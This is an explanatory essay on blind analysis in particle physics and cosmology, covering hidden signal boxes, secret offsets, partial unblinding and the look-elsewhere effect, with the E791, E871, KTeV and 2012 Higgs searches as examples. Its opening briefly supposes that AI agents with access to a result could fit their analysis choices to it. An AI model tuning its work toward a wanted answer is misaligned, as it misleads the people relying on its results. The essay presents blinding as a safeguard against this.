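# Blind analysis in particle physics and cosmology, and its use as a model for AI analysts

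## What a blind analysis is and the bias it guards against

In a blind analysis, researchers make all their analysis choices before they can see the result those choices produce. While part of the answer is hidden, they decide which data to keep, how to correct for instrument faults and how large an uncertainty to quote. They then fix these choices and look at the result. This is meant to keep them from unintentionally steering a measurement toward the value they expect or hope for. Particle physicists took up the practice in the 1990s, and cosmologists and gravitational-wave astronomers have since developed their own versions. The same concern now extends to AI agents, language models that plan, write and run code over many steps with little human input, because an agent with access to the result can also fit its choices to it.

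The social scientist Robert MacCoun and the astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter, whose 2015 definition Christensen quotes, have one investigator or, more typically, a computer program hide the information. They want the analysis code debugged and the decisions made before anyone sees the result. The person or program that holds the hidden information is the key-holder. Everyone else may still look at most of the data, and may correct a mistake found late if they report the correction. A blind analysis can still give a wrong answer.

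The name recalls the blind trials of medicine, but the two practices hide different things. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who the placebo. This protects the data, since a patient who expects to recover may feel better, and a doctor who knows the treatment may behave differently. It can still leave the trial's statisticians free to try five analyses and publish the one they prefer. A particle detector records the same collisions whatever the physicists believe, but their beliefs can bias how they analyze the records. Physicists therefore hide the result from the analysts.

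Klein and Roodman's 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, made the general case for the method. It begins with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to add numbers and give the answer by pawing the ground. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a test in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and the horse failed. Hans had been reacting to small, unconscious movements by people who knew when he should stop.

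### The terms, in one simple search

The physicist Scott Oser invented a graduate student called Igor for a colloquium at the University of British Columbia (Oser 2010, *Blind Analyses*). Igor's search illustrates most of the vocabulary. He has about 2,500 *events*, which are the detector's records of single collisions or decays. Each record contains an energy and ten other quantities that run from 0 to 1. A theorist tells him to expect a new particle between 4 and 6 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the usual energy unit in particle physics). Any events that come from the new particle are the *signal*, and ordinary events that look similar are the *background*.

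The range from 4 to 6 GeV is Igor's *signal region*, and the data on either side are the *sidebands*. The new particle should contribute nothing to the sidebands, so he can count the background there and estimate how much to expect in the signal region.

Igor can also reduce the background. In simulations, the signal has slightly smaller values of the ten quantities than the background does, so he keeps only events below about 0.9 in each. A rule for keeping or discarding events is called a *cut*. Each of these cuts removes a tenth of the background and very little signal.

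Suppose an analyst expects 400 background events in the signal region, based on the sidebands. Random counts typically scatter by roughly their square root, here 20, which is one standard deviation, or one *sigma*. A count of 460 would be a three-sigma excess, and background alone produces an excess at least that large about once in 700 tries. Error bars use the same unit. In the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the standard compilation of particle properties, a quoted error marks a 68.3% confidence interval, which for a bell curve means one sigma either way.

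More data shrinks the random scatter relative to the count, but it doesn't correct an energy scale that reads 1% high or a wrong assumption about how the background curves between the sidebands. Physicists estimate the effects of such errors separately and quote them as a *systematic uncertainty*.

### How bias enters without dishonesty

Igor's simulation supports a cut near 0.9 but is too crude to show whether 0.88 or 0.92 would be better, so he uses the data to choose. For each quantity in turn, he tries boundaries between 0.88 and 0.92 and keeps the one that gives the largest excess between 4 and 6 GeV. Every value he picks is consistent with the simulation, and he would truthfully say that he has hardly tuned anything. Oser ran the same procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets that contained only background. The average excess rose from zero to 1.1 sigma, and the chance of a false three-sigma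 discovery rose from 0.2% to 4.5%.

Klein and Roodman calculate how tuning cuts on the data can create a false excess. In their example, the signal region starts with 2,500 background events, and each of ten cuts truly keeps 90% of background. About 872 events should survive (2,500 × 0.9¹⁰), with a standard deviation of about 29.5. If tuning raises the fraction each cut keeps in this dataset by an average of 1%, the number of surviving events rises by a factor of 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105. That adds 91 events, a 3.1 sigma excess with no real signal. Klein and Roodman note that an average gain of 1% per cut is hard to reach without aggressive tuning or an upward fluctuation already in the data. Oser's 1.1 sigma is a better guide to the average effect of mild tuning.

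Choosing among reasonable cuts can also bias a result. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, pointed out that the sensitivity of a measurement is often nearly flat over a wide range of cut values, while the measured value varies across that range by about its statistical uncertainty. An analyst then has no technical reason to prefer one cut in that range to another, but if they can see the result, it may influence their choice.

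Searches for very rare processes are even more exposed, because the result may depend on one or two events. Any event will seem odd in some way if examined closely enough. An analyst who doubts the signal can discard the event for that oddity, while one who believes in the signal can easily excuse it. Klein and Roodman describe this selection bias as perhaps the most dangerous kind.

Bias can also enter through the correction of mistakes. Oser describes an analyst who gets a strange result, spends two days checking, and finds and fixes a genuine bug, after which the measurement agrees with the prediction. Nothing in that is improper, but the analyst might not have found the bug if the first result had looked right. Suppose the code contains two errors that shift the result by equal amounts in opposite directions, so that they cancel. An analyst who looks for errors only when the result seems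 too high will fix the one that raises it and leave the one that lowers it. The result will then be too low, even though the correction was valid.

A related failure is to stop checking for errors once the answer looks right. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common bias in their field. Oser's example is a 1915 experiment in which Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas magnetised a hanging iron cylinder and measured how far it twisted, to test whether circling electrons cause magnetism. Theory at the time predicted that the ratio they were measuring would be 1, in suitable units, and they found 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is close to 2, almost ten of their error bars away. They knew that stray magnetic fields and alignment problems made the experiment difficult, but in Oser's telling, they believed they had these effects under control once the number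 matched the theory.

Bias can affect the selection of whole datasets as well as single events. In the 1960s physicists reported that the A2, a short-lived particle, showed up as two narrow peaks where there should have been one, and theorists tried to explain the split. The experimenters had been discarding entire runs in which the split did not appear. The detector was so complicated that they could always find some fault with a run, so in practice they were judging the data by whether the split appeared.

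Choosing among methods has the same effect, which grows with the number of methods the analyst tries. In Oser's medical example, 199 groups each test a useless drug with a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and the chance that at least one of them gets a "significant" result is 18%. One analyst who runs 199 variants of an analysis on a single dataset raises the chance of a false positive somewhat less, because the variants share data and so tend to agree, but readers have no record of the variants that go unreported.

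### Dunnington's angle

Frank Dunnington saw the problem in the early 1930s, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, *e/m*. Anyone joining the dispute over its value knew the competing results. Campbell (1931) recounts in a Caltech thesis that measurements on electrons inside atoms disagreed so badly with those on free electrons that the physicist Raymond Birge had suggested there might be two values of *e/m*.

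Dunnington's value for the electron's charge-to-mass ratio depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make this angle close to 340° but not to tell him the exact figure. He then took his data and worked through his corrections using the nominal angle. He measured the true angle and put it in the formula only when he was ready to publish. He wrote in the paper, "It is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value." His result was (1.7571 ± 0.0015) × 10⁷ electromagnetic units per gram, which Kinsler (1934) cites alongside other measurements. The modern value is 1.7588 × 10⁷, slightly more than one of his error bars away.

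The trick worked because the answer could not be calculated without one number that no other step needed. Few later experiments are so simple, and blinding did not become common in particle physics for another sixty years. Klein and Roodman date its modern start to about 1990 and a Brookhaven National Laboratory experiment called E791, which searched for a forbidden decay of the kaon and did not look at the data in the region where that decay would appear until the cuts were final. Physicists had been discussing the idea for at least ten years by then. By the end of the 1990s, the KTeV experiment had added a secret offset to a precision measurement, also on kaons. The BABAR collaboration, which studied B mesons at Stanford, at first had reservations about blinding, but Roodman reported in 2003 that it had become the collaboration's standard method.

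### The evidence that bias occurred

The best-known story of this bias comes from Richard Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science*, a 1974 commencement address at Caltech. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the charge of the electron, from his experiment with falling oil drops, was too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later experimenters each got a number a little above the last, instead of going straight to the right value. He said they looked harder for errors when their result was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

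Feynman gave no references, and the published record fits his account only loosely. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tabulates seventeen values from 1913 to 1951. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 1.592 ± 0.003, more than three of his error bars below the modern 1.6022. An X-ray measurement of 1928 gave 1.5924, and another of 1929 gave 1.5988 with an error bar wide enough to reach the modern value. By 1931 a third had given 1.6031, slightly above the modern value. These results could be read as a short climb, but only two experiments outside the oil-drop method gave low values, and the oil-drop results that stayed low shared the viscosity problem, which is enough to explain them without any psychological bias.

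The Particle Data Group publishes plots of how its recommended values have changed between editions, and physicists often cite them as evidence that experimenters follow earlier results. Some values jump sharply and then settle. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), a blog post, reproduces the group's own commentary, which attributes such jumps to important new data or the removal of older data, and calls most of the plots "a dull progression toward greater precision". Klein and Roodman don't think the plots prove anything by themselves. Each point in the Particle Data Group's *History plots* (2024) is the value the group published that year, usually an average over many experiments, so neighbouring points share most of their data and are bound to lie close together.

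They therefore went back to the individual measurements of four quantities: the lifetimes of the neutron and of the short-lived kaon, the mass of the Λ particle, and a ratio that governs neutron decay. They compared each measurement with the average that existed when it appeared, and then with the value accepted in 2004. They used chi-squared, which adds up the squared differences in units of the error bar and should be close to the number of measurements, here 83. It was 131.2 against the earlier averages and 249.7 against the 2004 values. The measurements agreed better with averages the experimenters could have read beforehand than with the 2004 values, the best available estimate of the truth.

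Klein and Roodman themselves say the effect is not striking and call the choice of quantities "selected (and hence biased!)". The same pattern would appear if experiments shared undiscovered faults in a common technique, or if a physical correction that nobody knew about for decades shifted all the early results together. Their other example is the speed of light, which four measurements from 1930 to 1940 all put 17 km/s too low, and it has the same weakness.

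Measurements that agree too well can also be a sign of bias. Roodman examined measurements of the ratio of two B mesons' lifetimes and found a chi-squared of 4.5, where about 13 was expected. If the error bars were correct, a value that small would occur only 1.5% of the time. This is suspicious, but particle physics has hundreds of averages, and a search through them would turn up several such cases by chance.

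The largest count comes from cosmology. Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, collected 637 published values of twelve quantities from 1990 to 2010 and measured how far each lay from the results of WMAP, a satellite that mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang. People sometimes cite the paper as proof that cosmologists' results huddle together. For most quantities it found no such thing. Before 2000 the values lay about two error bars off on average, so the quoted errors were too small by a factor of about two, and over the whole period 19% of the measurements were more than two sigma out, against the 5% that a bell curve predicts. After 2000 the average fell to about one, which Croft and Dailey take as the mark of realistic error bars. (For a bell curve the average distance is really 0.8, so the later errors may still have been a little small.)

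The exception is dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. Of the 28 values for its share of the cosmic energy budget published from 2003 on, only 2 lay more than one sigma from the WMAP figure, when about 9 should have. If the 28 were independent, chance would produce so few outliers roughly 0.2% of the time. One of the two was four sigma away. Without it, the chi-squared per measurement drops to 0.26, about a quarter of the expected value.

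But the 28 were not independent. They came from about 11 groups, some of which probably worked from the same observations, and in some cases the analysts may have fed the WMAP results into their own calculations as a starting assumption, which would pull the answers toward WMAP with no bias at all. Cautious authors may also have padded their error bars. Croft and Dailey list these explanations themselves, note that the clumpiness of matter shows no such effect, and suggest only that more blind analysis would be a good idea. I<br>

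t would take a record of each group's assumptions and datasets to go further, and they did not keep one.

The closest thing to a direct test of this bias is an experiment done first with the results visible and then with them hidden. In the early 1980s, William Fairbank's group levitated small niobium spheres and reported charges of one third of an electron's, which free particles are not supposed to carry. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that they repeat the work with random numbers, unknown to them, added to the charges. Oser reports that when they subtracted the random numbers at the end, the fractional charges had disappeared. The result changed when the procedure did, but the second run also used new data, and one case can't show how often such bias occurs.

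Klein and Roodman concede that they cannot say conclusively whether bias has influenced measurements in their field, but their argument for blinding does not depend on showing that it has. Physicists can estimate most sources of error, such as a misaligned detector, and include them in the quoted uncertainty. Nobody can estimate experimenter's bias, because that would require knowing what the same people would have done without seeing the result, so the only remedy is to prevent it. Prevention matters more as experiments become more expensive, since a biased result may stand for years if nobody can afford to repeat the experiment. Klein and Roodman recommend blinding only against this bias, since it does not prevent deliberate fraud or correct a fault in the apparatus.

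Physicists who dislike blinding often propose giving the data to two independent teams instead. This is a good way to catch blunders, but Oser objects that the second team may consider itself finished as soon as it gets the same answer as the first.

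## Hiding the region where a signal would appear

Dunnington could hide his answer by hiding one angle. A search for a new particle or a forbidden decay has no such number to hide, because its result is a count of events. But physicists often know where those events would appear and can hide that part of the data, called the *box*. Klein and Roodman recommend a hidden box for every rare-decay search in which physicists know beforehand what the signal would look like and can estimate the background inside the box without looking there.

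### From simulation to opening

Physicists start by simulating many examples of the decay they are looking for and passing them through a computer model of the detector to see what mass and momentum it would record. Because the detector measures imperfectly, the simulated decays spread over a small patch around the true values, called the signal region. The hidden box should be somewhat larger, so that the physicists can still adjust the signal region inside it as the analysis improves. They can't extend the signal region outside the box, because they have already seen the events there.

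Software then leaves the events in the box out of the plots and files the analysts use. A physicist on shift may still see single collisions on a monitor. Klein and Roodman think this is harmless in most experiments, because one event gives no information about the final answer. They make an exception for open-ended searches for unusual events, since anyone who has noticed one will tend to design a selection that keeps it.

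Analysts estimate the background in the box from the sidebands. Suppose that together the sidebands are four times as wide as the box and hold 12 events. If the background is flat, the box should hold 3 background events. A count of 12 has a random scatter of about 3.5, so the estimate is 3 ± 0.9. Most backgrounds slope or curve, so analysts fit a smooth function to the visible data and read off its value inside the box.

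Predicting the background from the sidebands works only if the cuts leave the background smooth. In its search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), described in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, the CMS Collaboration (2012) trained a machine-learning classifier to pick out the most signal-like pairs of photons, which the Higgs can decay into. To avoid distorting the background, CMS physicists gave the classifier only inputs that carry no information about the mass of the pair. A classifier that could work out the mass might have favoured background pairs near the simulated Higgs mass, creating a peak that the sidebands did not predict.

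For some backgrounds, physicists instead use a control region, made by altering the cuts until one background dominates. The Higgs can also decay to four leptons (here electrons or muons), and other particles sometimes imitate a lepton. To estimate how often this happens, CMS physicists loosened their lepton requirements in two different ways and counted the events that passed. They multiplied each count by the probability, measured on separate data, that such a particle passes the normal requirements. The two estimates agreed within their uncertainties.

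Once they have estimated the background, the analysts choose their cuts by *expected sensitivity*, the result they would get on average if the signal were real. Suppose a loose cut would keep 10 signal events and 25 background events. The background typically fluctuates by about 5 events, the square root of 25, so the signal would stand out by 2 sigma. A tighter cut that keeps 8 signal and 9 background events would give 2.7 sigma, and a very tight cut that keeps 5 signal and 4 background events would give 2.5, so the analysts choose the 2.7-sigma cut. The signal numbers come from simulation and the background numbers from the sidebands, so the choice does not depend on the data in the box.

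They then freeze the analysis and, usually once colleagues outside the analysis team have approved, open the box and count.

### What an analyst could do with the box open

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of seeing *n* events when *b* are expected is *bⁿe⁻ᵇ/n!*. If a signal region should contain 3 background events, the chance of seeing 8 or more from background alone is 1.2%, so a physicist who found 8 would have a mildly interesting excess.

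Suppose the analyst can see inside the region and has 20 equally defensible selections to choose from, each with 3 expected events. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows 8 or more is 1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰, or 21%, but an analyst who reports only that one will still quote 1.2%.

The 21% is calculated for 20 independent selections. Real selections share many of their events, so the true chance is between 1.2% and 21%. With the box closed, the analyst must choose one selection before seeing any of the 20 counts, so the quoted 1.2% is correct.

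The calculated probability is correct only if the background estimate is. The sidebands in the earlier example gave an estimate of 3 ± 0.9 events. If the true expectation is 3.9, the chance of 8 or more events is 4.5%, nearly four times the chance if it is 3. Hiding the box does not reduce this uncertainty, so the analysts have to include it in the final probability.

The opposite temptation arises when physicists expect to find nothing and want to set the tightest possible limit. A 90% upper limit is the average number of signal events at which the experiment would have only a 10% chance of seeing as few events as it did. If no background is expected and no events appear, the limit *s* solves *e⁻ˢ* = 0.1, which gives 2.30 events. If 3 events appear instead, it solves *e⁻ˢ*(1 + *s* + *s*²/2 + *s*³/6) = 0.1, which gives 6.68.

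An analyst who examines the three events and finds a reason to reject each one therefore tightens the limit almost threefold. To do that honestly, the experiment would have to run nearly three times as long and see no more events. Each reason may be sound on its own, but an analyst who can always find one will always report a limit of 2.30 events, even if a real signal produces 5 events on average.

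### The search for a forbidden kaon decay

Physicists on E791, the Brookhaven experiment that brought hidden boxes into use, faced this second temptation. They were looking for the long-lived neutral kaon decaying to a muon and an electron, which the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, does not allow. They expected no events, so even one would have mattered. Oser shows his audience a scatter plot of E791's events without the box and asks where they would draw it. Anyone who has already seen the points can easily draw it around a gap without meaning to.

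The experimenters defined the box by the combined mass of the muon and electron, which should equal the kaon's mass of about 498 MeV (megaelectronvolts), and by their combined sideways momentum, which should be close to zero because the kaons travel along a known line. Most of the background came from kaons that decayed to a pion, an electron and a neutrino, after which the pion turned into a muon in flight. Neutrinos escape the detector, so these events usually have too little mass and too much sideways momentum. The experimenters tuned their cuts on events with large sideways momentum and opened the box only when they had finished. It contained no events. Arisaka and colleagues (1992), in *Improved upper limit on the branching ratio B(K0L→μ±e∓)*, concluded with 90% confidence that fewer than 3.9 in every 10¹¹ of these kaons decay to a muon and an electron, or fewer than 3.3 when they added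 earlier data.

Its successor, E871, took data in 1995 and 1996. In *New Limit on Muon and Electron Lepton Number Violation*, Ambrose, Arroyo and colleagues describe a hidden box that covered masses from 490 to 505 MeV, about five standard deviations of the mass measurement on either side of the kaon's mass, and squared sideways momentum up to 100 (MeV/c)². The signal region they eventually chose inside the box reached only 20 (MeV/c)².

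They also had a background that a simple extrapolation from lower masses would have missed. A pion decay mistaken for the signal can give a mass of at most 489.3 MeV if the detector measures both tracks correctly, and ordinary measurement error would raise almost none of these events to the kaon mass. But simulation suggested that if the electron scatters in the thin window of the vacuum chamber or the first tracking detector, the two tracks can appear to separate at a wider angle, which raises the calculated mass. Ambrose and colleagues looked for such events at high mass but outside the box, found them, and saw that they had lopsided momenta. If nothing had been done to remove it, this background would have put about one event in the signal region.

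They then varied several cuts together, along with the boundary of the signal region, to keep as much signal as possible while holding the expected background to 0.1 event. That leaves about a 10% chance of a background event appearing in the region. They decided against reducing the background by another factor of ten because that would have removed half the signal and doubled the limit set by an empty region.

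The signal region was empty, and the limit was 4.7 × 10⁻¹². The formula for the limit uses the 2.3 events from the calculation above. If three events had survived and the experimenters had not subtracted any background, the limit would have been about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. By then, nobody could have adjusted a cut to remove an event without admitting it.

### Opening the Higgs searches in June 2012

The Higgs searches had much more background than the kaon experiments and a signal whose mass no theory predicted. Earlier experiments had narrowed the possible range, and the 2011 data from the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, showed excesses of about 3 sigma near 125 GeV. Both collaborations therefore knew where to look and what to hope for before they received new data from collisions at 8 TeV (teraelectronvolts) instead of 7. According to a CMS statement reprinted in Science in Public's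 *Observation of a New Particle with a Mass of 125 GeV*, the collaboration blinded its 2012 analysis so that the choice of cuts would not artificially enhance the excess.

CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012) describes the CMS procedure. The physicists hid the range from 114.4 to 127 GeV, where the Higgs was most likely to be if it existed, and redesigned each analysis to maximise expected sensitivity. Before taking the 2012 data, they agreed to look at the hidden range in two steps. On 15 June they would look at the first 3 inverse femtobarns (a unit for the amount of collider data). After that they would only add new data as it passed quality checks, up to a pause in the LHC's running planned for late June.

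Hundreds of people watched the results on 15 June, in the room or by video. The excess near 125 GeV had grown. Preposterous Universe's *Unblinding the Higgs*, a blog post by the physicist Sean Carroll about recordings of the internal talks, puts the significance that day just past four sigma. By the public announcement on 4 July, CMS had reached 5.0 sigma, the customary threshold for claiming a discovery. A Standard Model Higgs boson would have given 5.8 on average. The accelerator's schedule had fixed the end date, so the collaboration did not choose to stop because the significance had reached five.

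In *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2012) used different procedures for different decays. For decays to two photons and to four leptons, it tuned the analysis on simulation and froze it before looking at the 8 TeV data. Decays to two W bosons were harder because each W decay produces a neutrino that escapes detection, so the signal is a broad surplus with no narrow peak. For these decays, the collaboration hid the region where a Higgs of 110 to 140 GeV would appear until control samples, each dominated by one of the main backgrounds, agreed with predictions. In one control sample, the simulated W-pair background matched the data well, with a scale factor of 1.06 ± 0.06. The collaboration then found 185 events in the largest category, where it expected 142 ± 16 from background and 20 from a Higgs.

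ATLAS found a combined significance of 5.9 sigma. It measured the particle's mass as 126.0 GeV, and CMS measured it as 125.3 GeV, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV.

The blinding was strictest for the 2012 data. Both collaborations also reworked parts of their 2011 analyses. CMS applied the same formal rules to that work, but physicists had already seen an excess in the 2011 data. The 2012 data, taken at 8 TeV, gave 3.8 sigma in CMS and 4.9 sigma in ATLAS on their own, so most of the evidence came from data that nobody could have used to tune the cuts.

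An analyst who chose among the CMS photon analyses after seeing their results could have claimed an extra half sigma of significance. The main analysis gave 4.1 sigma. A second, with a different background model and nearly the same expected sensitivity, gave 4.6, and a simpler cross-check gave 3.7. CMS had fixed its analyses in advance and reported 4.1 as its result.

Some numbers in the discovery papers did not have this protection. CMS reports nine four-lepton events where it expected 3.8 from background, but that count covers 121.5 to 130.5 GeV, the three bins of the plot where the excess appeared. The count therefore illustrates the excess but is a poor test of it. CMS calculates the significance from a fit over the whole mass range.

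### Opening a small part first

Many experiments partially unblind by looking at a small fraction of the data first. IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, commonly develops its searches on about 10% of its data. The collaboration calls this portion a *burn sample* because the physicists use it up in development and usually leave it out of the final result. They check real data early because the background, mostly muons from cosmic rays, is hard to simulate exactly, and a tenth of the data will reveal gross errors in the simulation.

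Klein and Roodman collect earlier examples of experiments that let analysts see a small part of the data. The kaon experiment E888 hid a signal box but let its analysts see 10% of the data inside. The LIGO gravitational-wave observatory tuned one of its searches on 10% of the data and then discarded that part. MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, opened only 0.5% of its data and also kept a hidden box. AI agents that analyse collider data have since used a similar step with 10% of the data.

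The amount a partial opening reveals depends mainly on the fraction of the data opened. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a signal that would reach 5 sigma in the full set would average only 1.6 sigma in a tenth of it, which is hard to tell from chance. In 30% of the data it would average 2.7 sigma, and the analysts would have a fair idea of the result.

The open sample can also bias the final result. If the analysts tune their cuts until the count in the open sample is one standard deviation too high, and then keep that sample in the total, a 10% sample shifts the final result by about 0.3 sigma and a 30% sample by more than half a sigma. Klein and Roodman advise discarding the open sample if it exceeds about 30% of the data. Discarding it reduces sensitivity only modestly, because sensitivity grows with the square root of the amount of data. An experiment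 that discards 10% of its data loses about 5% of its sensitivity, and one that discards 30% loses 16%.

The opened sample may be too small to reveal the problem it was meant to find. If a 10% sample contains no background events, the limit of 2.30 events applies only to that sample, and the other 90% of the data could still contain about 21 events. Roodman describes choosing the sample size as a trade-off with no agreed answer.

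The open part of the data must also resemble the rest. Detectors change over months and beams vary from hour to hour, so a sample taken from the first weeks of running could miss a fault that appears later. Klein and Roodman suggest choosing the sample at random, using blocks of time instead of single events when neighbouring events are related.

Even a well-chosen sample gives only partial protection. It stops analysts from tuning cuts to random fluctuations in the hidden data, because those fluctuations differ from the ones they have seen, but they can still work toward an expected value. If the open tenth disagrees with theory and they look for mistakes until it agrees, any error left in the method will affect the other nine tenths too.

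The CMS opening on 15 June was also partial but much larger, revealing 3 of the 5.3 inverse femtobarns that CMS eventually used from 2012. The analysts then knew the rough answer, and only the freeze kept them from adjusting the analysis as the remaining data came in.

### Backgrounds and signals in the wrong place

A sideband estimate assumes that the background outside the box continues inside it. But another decay of the same particle, with one of its products misidentified, can pile up close to the signal's mass and hardly appear in the sidebands. E871 avoided an unpleasant surprise because its physicists knew from simulation which feature to look for. If physicists leave such a background out of their simulation, they will find more events in the box than they predicted.

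Klein and Roodman accept two responses when the events in the box are plainly background that an obvious cut would have removed. The physicists can keep the events and accept a weaker limit, or they can apply the forgotten cut, say in the paper that they did so after opening the box, and work out how the change affects the statistics. The physicists may also conclude that an excess is background because its events look nothing like the expected signal, but judging events one by one after opening the box brings back much of the freedom that the box had removed. Klein and Roodman therefore want experiments to settle the procedure before opening the box.

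The reverse problem occurs when a signal lies outside the box. Suppose Igor hides 4 to 6 GeV and the particle is at 6.5 GeV. Its events then fall in his sideband, where he counts them as background. This raises his background estimate for the box, and he may miss the particle.

Klein and Roodman retell a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose group was looking for the decay of a pion to an electron and a neutrino. An earlier experiment had limited the decay's rate to about one in a million, so Richter's group put all its effort into reducing backgrounds. Then a group at CERN reported the decay at about one in ten thousand. When Richter changed the timing of his measurement, the signal was plainly visible, and he said they could have seen it on the first day. The experiment wasn't blind, but hiding the signal region encourages the same concentration on background. A small unblinded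 sample would have revealed a signal of that size.

The box is also unsuitable when physicists need the signal events to check their work. For example, to measure how often a common decay occurs, they need to know what fraction of the decays the detector catches, and they have to compare real signal events with simulated ones to find out. Klein and Roodman reserve the box for signals so rare that the few events found would not help with this comparison.

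### Searching in many places at once

Even when a hidden box keeps an analyst from choosing among 20 selections, the search may still cover 20 places where a signal could appear. If the analyst applies one frozen selection to 20 separate mass ranges, each with 3 expected background events, the chance that background alone puts 8 or more events in at least one range is again 21%. The full 21% applies here because the ranges share no events.

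Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. The *local* significance of a peak measures how rarely background alone would produce one that large at that particular mass. The *global* significance measures how rarely it would do so anywhere in the range searched, and is always lower. The ratio of the two probabilities is the *trials factor*. ATLAS physicists note that it grows with the width of the search range and the significance of the peak, and also depends on how finely the detector measures mass.

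Both Higgs papers give the global figures. The trials factors below are approximate, worked out from the published significances.

| Experiment | Local significance | Masses searched | Global significance | Trials factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | 5.0 sigma | 115–130 GeV | 4.6 sigma | 7 |
| CMS | 5.0 sigma | 110–145 GeV | 4.5 sigma | 12 |
| ATLAS | 5.9 sigma | 110–150 GeV | 5.3 sigma | 30 |
| ATLAS | 5.9 sigma | 110–600 GeV | 5.1 sigma | 100 |

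The correction hardly matters for an effect this strong, but a trials factor of 12 would reduce a three-sigma peak to about 2.1 sigma, which would excite few physicists. The correction also depends on which range counts as searched, and this is partly a matter of judgement. CMS and ATLAS each gave two ranges, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

Masking does not correct for the look-elsewhere effect, because it controls when the analysts see the data and not how many places they look. CMS hid the data at the masses where the Higgs was most likely to be and fixed every cut, but the position of the peak still came from the data after the hidden region was opened. Analysts have to calculate the correction, for example by simulating many datasets that contain only background and counting how often a peak at least as large appears anywhere in the search range.

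Nobody can correct a signal's significance for the number of places people searched without knowing that number, and often there is no record of it. Oser's example is Cygnus X-3, a source in our galaxy from which several experiments in the 1980s reported high-energy gamma rays, typically at 3 to 4 sigma and after much manipulation of the data. Far more sensitive detectors, with blind analyses, later saw nothing. The source may have switched off, but Oser thinks it more likely that the early signals were chance fluctuations and that nobody had counted the trials.

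Searches for new particles of unknown mass, which physicists call bump hunts, are therefore both especially exposed to bias and hard to blind by hiding a signal region. Klein and Roodman say that splitting the data is the only method they describe that can readily be used for them. The analysts search one part of the data freely and keep the other closed. If they find a peak in the open part, they know exactly where to look in the closed part, and a peak there needs no correction for having searched many masses. The Higgs searches did something similar on a large scale, since the 2011 data had suggested a mass of 125 GeV before anyone opened the 2012 data.

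The peak often fails to reappear. Oser describes a group that thought it had found a new particle in collisions of heavy atomic nuclei. The physicists then took a new dataset, split it into an open part and a blind part, and compared the two. The blind part did not confirm the discovery.

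## Adding a secret offset to a measured number

A hidden box works when only a few events, in a known place, determine the answer. In a precision measurement, the answer depends on events throughout the data. To measure a particle's average lifetime, for instance, physicists fit a curve to the decay times of all the particles they recorded. If they hid half of the events, the other half would still give nearly the same lifetime, so they keep the data in view and hide the number that comes out of the fit. Klein and Roodman recommend this for experiments that measure a single precise quantity, provided that quantity does not depend directly on a count of events.

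### What the analysts can still see

Let *x* be the fitted value. The software draws a random number *D* from a known distribution and displays only *x* + *D*. The same random seed always produces the same *D*, so the offset stays fixed throughout the analysis. The analysts know the distribution but not *D*, which they subtract only after freezing the rest of the analysis.

Suppose Igor measures a lifetime. His fit finds 2.20 microseconds, the offset is −0.47, and his screen shows 1.73. He then splits the data by season. The summer data give 2.23 and the winter data 2.17, but he sees 1.76 and 1.70. The difference is 0.06 either way, because

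(*x*₁ + *D*) − (*x*₂ + *D*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

He can therefore test whether results from different seasons agree, whether the lifetime drifts when he tightens a cut, and whether two halves of the detector give the same answer. He can also calculate his error bar, since adding a constant doesn't change how much the results scatter. He can't compare his result with a published lifetime *p*, because the difference he sees is (*x* − *p*) + *D*.

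The same algebra can break the blinding. Anyone who learns the true *x* for the same data by another route can subtract it from the displayed value to get *D*, then use *D* to recover the true value behind every other displayed number. For example, a colleague might run the fit with the offset switched off, or a plot might be clear enough to read the lifetime from it. Igor could also find *D* by running simulated data with a known lifetime of 2.00 through the same program. If the screen shows 1.53, the offset must be −0.47. Simulated data therefore need a different offset or none at all. Igor could guess *D* by assuming that his answer equals the published one, but he couldn't use that guess to test the assumption.

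An offset hides the value of the result but not which way it moves. If Igor changes a cut and the display rises by 0.05, the real result has also risen by 0.05. This is harmless if he hopes to match a published value, since he doesn't know whether he is above or below it. But if he wants a larger number, for example because theory predicts zero and anything else would be a discovery, he could keep each change that raises the display. To prevent this, the software can also multiply *x* by a hidden sign, +1 or −1. Igor would still see that the change moved the result by 0.05, but not in which direction.

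### Kaons and B mesons

KTeV, a kaon experiment at Fermilab, was the first to use a hidden offset, according to Klein and Roodman. It measured ε′/ε, which is zero unless kaon decays themselves treat matter and antimatter differently, an effect called direct CP violation. Two earlier experiments had disagreed by about 2.5 sigma, and theorists' estimates ran from a few times 10⁻⁴ to perhaps 15 × 10⁻⁴. KTeV aimed for an uncertainty of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

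KTeV measured ε′/ε through a ratio of two ratios. One compares how often long-lived and short-lived kaons decay to two neutral pions, and the other makes the same comparison for charged pions. The first ratio divided by the second equals 1 − 6 × ε′/ε, so an error of 0.1% in this double ratio shifts ε′/ε by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is as large as the planned error bar. KTeV used a simulation to correct the ratio of long-lived to short-lived decays by roughly 10% for decays that the detector missed. An error of 1% in the size of that correction would be enough to shift ε′/ε by the full planned error bar.

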